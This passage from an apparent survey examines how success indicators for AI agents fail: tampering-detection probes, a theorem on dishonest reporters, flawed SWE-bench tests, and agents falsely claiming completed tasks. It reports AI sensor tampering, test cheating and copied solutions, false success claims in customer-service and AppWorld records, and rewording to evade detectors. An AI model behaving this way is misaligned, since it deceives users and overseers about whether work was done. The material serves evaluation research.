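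Roger and colleagues point out that a method that looks for signs of attempted tampering may not be able to tell whether the AI tampered with the sensors or protected them from someone else's tampering. In both cases, someone tried to interfere and the readings are good. A user who rejected both would penalise the AI for protecting the sensors as it was supposed to.

### A test of detection methods in 2023

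Roger and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, built four datasets to test whether a detector can find tampering without any labelled examples of it. Each dataset has a *trusted* part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an *untrusted* part, where they sometimes don't and the detector gets no labels showing when. An example whose measurements are all positive is a *real positive* if the task succeeded and a *fake positive* if it failed.

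| Dataset | The question | The measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Does a short program leave the diamond in a simulated vault? | Three properties of the vault's contents | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Will the AI in a story make its target profit? | Three audits, with results predicted by GPT-4 | The best method helped but was far from perfect |
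| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Three questions about an edited version of it | The best method helped but fell well short of the ceiling |
| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | Five to ten test cases | No method gave a significant improvement |

The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then looked in the model's internal state for a signal that separates real positives from fake ones. Most of their methods used a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads this internal state.

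The most successful method used the traces of failed tampering. If an AI interferes with two cameras but succeeds with only one, the footage will be inconsistent. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish these inconsistent cases from trusted ones and applied it to cases where every measurement was positive, hoping that successful tampering would look like failed tampering inside the model. They trained another probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the theory that fake positives would differ more from the trusted examples than real ones would.

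The score is the probability that a detector rates a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing would give 0.5. On the diamond dataset, with a small code model, the probe for inconsistency scored 0.93 and the probe for strangeness 0.91. A third method, which changed the model's training, scored 0.89. The paper is inconsistent about whether four of the methods came close to the ceiling set by a probe trained on the true answers, describing them as close in one passage but not in another.

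To use such a score, someone has to choose a cut-off. The researchers estimated one from the scores, without the true answers, and aimed to let through 5% of fake positives. The two probes actually let through 3.8% and 3.5%.

The results were worst on function correctness, the dataset closest to a problem that programmers already face, possibly because it contains no traces of failed tampering. An incorrect program often passes some tests and fails others without any tampering, so mixed results are not a sign of it. The models also had difficulty predicting the test results at all, which leaves little information for a probe to detect.

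Roger and colleagues generated the examples in advance and did not train an AI to tamper, so the experiments didn't test the detectors against an AI trying to evade them. They point out that an AI in training has an incentive to avoid inconsistent readings, so it may leave few failed attempts for a detector to learn from. They suggest having people produce partial tampering on purpose, or training a copy of the AI to tamper in an environment where it can do less harm. A score of 0.93 on fixed examples is encouraging evidence that the signal exists, but it doesn't show that the detector is safe to use with a helper that adapts to it.

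### A causal model of honest reporting

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem of the two reporters precisely, using *causal influence diagrams*. These are networks of variables joined by arrows. The variables are features of the world, decisions and rewards. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that whoever makes the decision can see that variable.

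In a diagram of the vault, Y could stand for whether the diamond is there. Y influences the footage, and the AI uses the footage, along with anything else it observes, to choose an answer D. An evaluator, E, judges whether the diamond is there, and the AI gets a reward of 1 if D matches E's judgement and 0 otherwise. Y is *latent* for the evaluator, meaning the evaluator cannot observe it directly, so the reward can depend on Y only through what the evaluator believes.

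Friedl and colleagues then define the properties a reporter might have:

- An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, so D = Y.
- An answer is *honest* if it is the value of Y that the AI considers most probable, given what it has observed.
- An *evaluation simulator* gives the answer that the evaluator would consider most probable. This is a more general version of ARC's human simulator.
- An agent is *robustly capable* if it chooses the best available strategy for its reward however conditions change.

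A person can be honest without being truthful, as when a football referee relies on a linesman's mistaken report and calls a player offside. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that is capable enough and has enough information to determine the answer is honest exactly when it is truthful. Correct feedback therefore rewards honesty in such an agent, at least during training.

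Feedback that contains mistakes can reward dishonesty if the AI can learn to predict them. Suppose that when a certain kind of footage appears, the diamond is gone 90% of the time, but the evaluator always believes it is there. The AI then earns the full reward every time it answers "there" and nothing when it gives the honest answer, "gone". The paper's Theorem 5.1 generalises this result, showing that every robustly capable agent is dishonest if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training. Random mistakes are less harmful. If the evaluator is wrong one time in ten and nobody can predict when, the honest answer still earns the most on average.

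Theorem 5.2, the main impossibility result, covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. The honest agent and the evaluation simulator then do equally well in training. If the training method doesn't distinguish between agents that do equally well, it may produce the evaluation simulator. Such a method therefore can't guarantee an honest agent, though it could still produce one by luck. The theorem doesn't give the probability of getting the simulator.

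This proof relies heavily on the assumption of indifference. Real training methods usually favour some solutions, such as simpler ones, over others. ARC's builders were looking for a preference that would favour the direct translator, and the theorem doesn't show that none exists. It also doesn't rule out training that uses information from inside the model. Friedl and colleagues themselves suggest using interpretability methods, which analyse a model's internal workings, to provide feedback.

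The model also leaves out some of what makes the vault problem hard. It assumes that the AI and the people divide the world into the same variables, so the problem of finding a diamond among billions of particles doesn't arise. Theorem 5.1 also assumes that the AI's answer affects only its reward, so it applies to a reporter that describes the evidence dishonestly but not to a planner that changes the evidence.

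### Paying for safety with missed successes

Several of these remedies reduce false reassurance by rejecting doubtful cases, some of which will be successes. If the user accepts a result only when every sensor agrees, one broken camera will turn the indicator negative even when the task has succeeded. Mechanistic anomaly detection can also reject a good result because it came about in an unfamiliar way.

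Whether held-out goals rule out good solutions depends on which conditions the user holds back. A commenter on *Detect Goodhart and shut down* distinguished conditions the user really wants from conditions that only describe how the user expects the AI to do the task. If the user wants quiet, nothing is lost by rejecting a plan that makes a terrible noise. But if the user insists on the kitchen kettle, an AI that finds a better way to make coffee will fail the check. A user who wants unexpected solutions can therefore hold back only a few conditions of the second kind.

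A detector that rejects some real successes can still be worth using if it catches most of the fakes. In the untrusted part of the diamond training data, real positives outnumbered fake ones four to one, so a user who accepted every positive reading would be right 80% of the time. Suppose a detector lets through 3.8% of the fakes and rejects 20% of the real successes (the 20% is an invented figure). Then nearly 99% of the cases it accepts are genuine.

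Roger and colleagues consider false alarms the less serious error in training. If an AI gets a low reward for correct code that looks wrong, it has a reason to write correct code that also looks correct. This works when the AI can succeed in a way the detector recognises. If the only good plans are unlike anything in the trusted cases, the detector may reject them all, and the user has to extend the trusted cases or do without the result.

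Keeping a sensor out of training reduces viability much less, because a working sensor of the right kind rarely rejects a vault that still has the diamond in it. But the safety of this approach depends on what the AI knows about the sensor and how often the designers have already used it.

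## How do success indicators for AI agents go wrong in practice?

Most checks that developers run on AI agents are simple, such as running a set of tests, accepting the agent's report that it has finished, or asking another model to read the record of its work. Recent audits have compared these indicators with slower, more careful checks, such as having an engineer review the work or inspecting the contents of a database. The audits found many successes that the indicators had missed, as well as many failures that they had counted as successes.

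### Tests that reject correct work

The most closely audited indicators are the tests in SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from 2023. Each problem is based on a reported fault that developers later fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent sees a description of the fault and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Others already pass and should still pass afterward, which shows that the fix hasn't broken anything they cover. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

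The developers wrote these tests for their own fix, so the tests can reject a different fix that works just as well. To remove such cases, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems in 2024 and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems in a new audit had tests that reject correct solutions.

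In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the original fix. In one problem, the task is to make a program show type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. For example, one description covers a single fault, but the tests check three because the developers had fixed all three together. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

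The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI audited, although The Decoder reported it as a rate for the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and tests that reject correct solutions would be concentrated among these. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of all 500. The other 362 problems probably have few flaws of this kind, because o3 passed their tests consistently. Some of those tests may be too lenient, but an audit of problems that models fail cannot reveal that.

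If no honest solver could pass those 82 problems, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, and part of it came from the model remembering answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows it remembered that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. A model that remembers the answer can therefore pass a test that rejects other correct solutions.

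OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher counted 200 broken tasks out of 731 (27.4%), and a team of engineers counted 249 (34.1%).

A "broken" task can reject good work or accept bad work. Tests that are too strict, and prompts that are misleading or omit a requirement, cause missed successes. Tests that cover too little of the requested feature cause false reassurance, because an incomplete fix can pass. This last fault was the engineers' most common choice for 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents' review chose it for 4.1%. These figures imply that between 70% and 85% of the broken tasks have faults that tend to reject good work.

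However, the audit may have undercounted the lenient tests, because the reviewers looked closely only at 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and an incomplete fix that passes the tests leaves no such record.

*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. OpenAI's counts imply 23% to 25%. Yet the best models now pass 80.3% of the tasks, more than they could if the tests for those tasks rejected every honest solution, so some models must be passing tasks that the auditors consider broken. They may have guessed an unstated requirement by luck or copied the solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis dropped the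 benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

### Tests that pass unacceptable work

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, looked for the opposite error in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models. Nearly all of the changes had passed the tests. The reviewers decided whether they would accept each one into the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

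The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They would have accepted only 68% of these, so their verdicts are noisy. METR corrects for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose work they accept 34% of the time scores 50%. After the correction, about half of the changes that passed the tests would still not have been good enough. On average, the models scored 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

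How many of these passes count as false reassurance depends on the user's goal. Some changes didn't fix the fault or broke other code, which almost any user would consider a failure. The maintainers rejected others because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Someone who only wants the fault fixed would call these successes, but someone who has to maintain the code for years might not. Because the tests don't measure style, a pass can falsely reassure the second user.

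The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their changes after a review, so METR doesn't conclude that the models are incapable of better work. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and the human fixes averaged only about 17 lines. An earlier METR comparison used 18 much larger tasks and a single model, with METR's own staff as reviewers, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

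The maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a missed success, meaning valid work that the tests had rejected, on only one problem (3.7%). This seems to contradict OpenAI's audit, but the sample is so small that the true rate could be as high as 19%, and OpenAI and METR were asking different questions. OpenAI wanted to know whether a test could reject a correct solution, and METR whether a particular rejected solution was any good. A test that would reject some correct solutions can easily reject a bad one too.

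Neither study shows how often an agent passes by deliberately exploiting the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) isolates this behaviour by making the tests contradict the instructions. Suppose the instructions ask for the larger of two numbers and the test expects the smaller. An agent that follows the instructions will fail the test, so any agent that passes has violated them. The pass rate therefore measures how often agents cheat. This rate may differ on ordinary problems, where an agent that can find an honest solution has less to gain from cheating.

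### What to do with a pass obtained by cheating

Evaluators who find cheating must still decide how to score it, and their choice can greatly change the result. A common summary of an agent's ability is its *time horizon*, which Kwa and colleagues, as cited by Zhu and Cai, define as the time people need for tasks that the agent completes with 50% success. In June 2026, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours, or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating, and called none of these estimates robust.

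Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person 40 hours. It succeeds without cheating in 40 attempts, passes by cheating in 30 and fails in 30.

| Treatment of the 30 cheating attempts | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40% | Below 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 57% (40 of 70) | Above 40 hours |
| Count them as successes | 70% | Above 40 hours |

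The horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%. If the rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, a change of a few percentage points in the rate can move the horizon by many hours.

Counting cheating as failure suits a user who wants to know how often the work gets done. It may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheated might also have managed the task honestly. Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated assumes they resemble the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on hard tasks. Counting them as successes means the score includes every false success the evaluators know about. Anyone who quotes a time horizon should therefore also give the scoring rule.

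Even when a figure is free of cheating, users can't tell from it how long to leave an agent alone. Zhu and Cai point out that the test tasks are cleaner than most real ones and that many uses require far more than 50% reliability.

### Agents that report success falsely

In everyday use there is often no test suite, and the user has only the agent's own report that the task is done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often such reports are false. One set of records covered 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents built on eight model families. A database showed whether the agent had changed the booking or issued the refund.

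The agents failed in 1,730 conversations. In 616 of these, the agent claimed success in its closing message. In 753, it admitted that it couldn't finish or handed the customer over, and the other 361 were unclear. A program sorted the messages by looking for phrases such as "successfully", and its labels matched a person's in 91.5% of 200 cases.

How serious these counts look depends on the denominator. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), a study of agents that do computer-aided design, uses two measures. The *silent-failure rate* is the share of all attempts that look valid and come with a claim of completion but fail a check. *Claim precision* is the share of completion claims that are true. In Advani's customer-service data, false claims make up 36% of failures but only 6% of all conversations. If every successful conversation also ended with a claim of success, about 93% of the claims were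 true. A customer told that a refund has gone through would then usually be right to believe it, though the same message would be less believable from an agent that failed more often.

False claims made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. Advani suggests that this independent check discourages false claims, but adds that it would take more settings of this kind to establish the cause.

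A second set of records came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated personal apps and write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent had written "success". The models are old, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. The figure leaves out two agent designs that wrote "success" every time they finished, so their entries could not distinguish success from failure.

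Agents can also fail to report success. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested embodied agents, which move around and handle objects. The model InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them. Instead, it usually kept moving. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this mistake in only four episodes.

The usual remedy is to have another model judge the record. Advani tried five judges with five different prompts on the customer-service conversations. Even with the full task specification, none scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, on the same scale used for the tampering detectors, where guessing gives 0.5. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work.

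Advani also reports that judges scored only 0.54 on AppWorld, but this is weak evidence against them. The test compared failed runs that claimed success with failed runs that admitted failure, and the judges were asked whether the agent had completed its task. A perfect judge would answer no for both groups and score about 0.5.

A simple classifier that learned which words tend to accompany false claims did better, scoring 0.83 on customer-service tasks it had not seen in training. It is fast and cheap to run, and Advani recommends it for choosing which conversations people should review. But it detects wording that current agents tend to use, not whether a refund is missing. An agent that learned to word its closing messages differently could escape detection, so the classifier is not safe in the theory's sense.

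### Checking what changed, and what should not have

A better check is to inspect the state of the world after the agent has finished. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) built a simulated world of shops, restaurants, clinics and people, each with its own records or mailbox. If the task is to book a table, the grader checks the restaurant's records for a booking in the right name. It also checks for changes that nobody requested, such as a second booking or an email to a stranger. AppWorld also checks for unintended changes, according to *DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

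The final state doesn't show how the agent reached it. If an agent pays a deposit without asking, and the user would have agreed, the records look the same as if it had asked. So the grader also reads the log of the agent's actions. Advani cites a study by Cao and colleagues in which 27% to 78% of the successes on an earlier customer-service benchmark involved a breach of procedure, such as skipping a required check. That study relied partly on AI judges, so some of the doubts described above apply to its figures.

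An agent that does nothing would pass a test that only penalises unrequested actions. Olieslagers and colleagues therefore pair every trap, which tests safety, with a *matched control*, which tests viability through a nearly identical task in which acting is right. In one trap, the user asks the agent to "see what Dana thinks" about a draft that the user hasn't approved. The agent should ask before sending it, and the simulated user then says no. In the control, the user says yes and the agent must send the draft. An agent that never sent anything would pass every trap of this kind but fail every control.

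The study compares Fo, a personal assistant, with three models that had the same tools and only basic instructions. Fo avoided violations in 94% of trap runs, against 59% to 75% for the models. It passed 91% of the controls, against 94% to 95% for the models, so it held back slightly more often, but by far too little to explain the difference on the traps. It also completed 71% of ordinary errands, against 50% to 64%. Fo took more of the user's time, however, as the simulated user had to reply 0.82 times per trust task, against 0.23 to 0.50 times with the models.

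All five researchers work for Wajo, the company that makes Fo, and they decided which violations were serious. The graders had flagged 163 runs by the three plain models and 10 by Fo. The researchers read these runs and found clear harm in 76 of the 163 and none of the 10. The rest were debatable cases, grader mistakes or faults in the test. An independent team might classify the runs differently, and the researchers haven't yet measured how well the AI grader agrees with human raters.

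The grading also missed some failures. A privacy filter in Fo removed details the user had asked it to share, such as travel dates. This sometimes left the recipient without information they needed, but it didn't change any grades.

This method depends on the evaluators controlling the whole simulated environment, where they can read the restaurant's booking system and the mailbox of everyone the agent wrote to. An ordinary user can't read either, and may have only a confirmation email that the agent forwards. Good performance in the simulation is some reason to trust an agent, but the user still needs a success indicator for the next task.

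### How much checking is worth doing

Someone has to pay for a check, and it may not be the person who benefits from it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. The worker chooses whatever suits the worker best, and the institution lives with the outcome. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task themselves. The chance of success with a checked AI is then

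a + (1 − a) × f × w,

where a is the AI's success rate, w is the worker's own, and f is the chance that the worker notices an error.

In the paper's illustrative settings, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The institution gains 14 from a success and loses 12 from a failure, and also bears 30% of the worker's effort. Suppose that doing the task by hand takes the worker 2.5 units of effort. More effort spent on checking raises f, and a skilled checker gets a higher f from the same effort. The table shows the results when workers who check put in the amount of effort that is best for them.

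| What the worker does | Success rate | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Uses the AI without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Uses the AI and checks, with little skill | 71% | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Uses the AI and checks, with more skill | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

The skilled checker, who catches 58% of the AI's errors, makes everyone better off. A worker with very little skill gains nothing by checking and hands over the work unchecked, which saves effort but lowers the success rate by ten points. The worker in the third row is conscientious enough to check but catches only 23% of errors, so the institution would still have been better off without the AI. Each worker does what benefits them most, and none is lazy or overconfident.

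A better AI can make the outcome worse. Suppose a faster worker needs only 1 unit of effort to do the task by hand and can't spot the AI's errors at all. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, the worker does the task by hand, because that earns them 3.5 and delegating earns 3.1. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating earns 3.8 and the worker switches. The success rate then falls from the worker's own 75% to the AI's 70%, and the institution's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2. Huang and colleagues show that such switches are abrupt in their basic model, because a worker who gains even slightly from delegating does best to delegate everything.

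Huang and colleagues also fit the model to one radiologist's readings of 38 chest X-rays, where success meant getting all 14 possible findings right. The radiologist succeeded in 17 cases alone and in 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone succeeded in 14. Using the AI cut the average time per case by about a third. In the model's terms, the radiologist caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. A difference of two cases is weak evidence, and the paper offers the exercise as a way to estimate the model's quantities, not as a test of the model.

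The basic model leaves out missed successes because a worker who checks never rejects a correct answer. Real checkers sometimes do, and they would then have to redo good work. The AI's error rate is also fixed in the model, but a helper that learned what its checker overlooks could make f much smaller.

An institution that can observe workers' checking could pay them for it directly, and Huang and colleagues find that this makes them check more. But time spent on a check is only an indicator of care, since a worker can keep a document open for ten minutes without reading it.

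### Splitting the work until each part can be checked

A user can change the task instead of using more demanding checks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes "contract-first decomposition", in which the delegator hands over a piece of work only if the result can be verified precisely. If a piece is too subjective, costly or complicated to check, the delegator keeps splitting it until each part suits a method such as a formal proof or an automated test.

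Dividing a task into small contracts, each with its own check, lets the user settle what counts as success before the work starts, when the helper has not yet produced a result that merely looks good. A failed check also shows which part to redo. But arranging and checking many contracts takes effort, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that this may not be worthwhile for short, low-stakes tasks. Some work also has no checkable parts, however finely the user divides it. For tasks that are hard to verify, they say, the user needs either a highly trustworthy helper or expensive human oversight.

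A more basic objection is that a task can fail even when each of its parts passes its own check. Suppose a user splits a trip into a flight under $400, a hotel near the conference and a dinner reservation. An agent can meet all three conditions and still book a flight that lands after dinner. The user could add a check that the flight and the dinner fit together, but a task with ten parts has 45 pairs, and some conflicts, such as an exceeded budget, involve all the parts at once. METR's maintainers found the same problem in software, where some changes passed their tests but broke other code, even though SWE-bench includes tests meant to prevent that.

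After splitting a task, the user therefore also has to check that the goal is achieved if every part passes. In mathematics, this check can be one more step in a formal proof. For a computer program, the user can run the assembled program to see whether it works, although that misses faults that appear only later. Checking this is harder when the goal is a matter of judgement. Tomašev and colleagues give "design a compelling logo" as an example of a subjective task. A user could split it into checks on the size, the colours and the spelling of the company's name, but a dull logo could pass them all, so someone still has to look at the finished logo and decide whether it is compelling.
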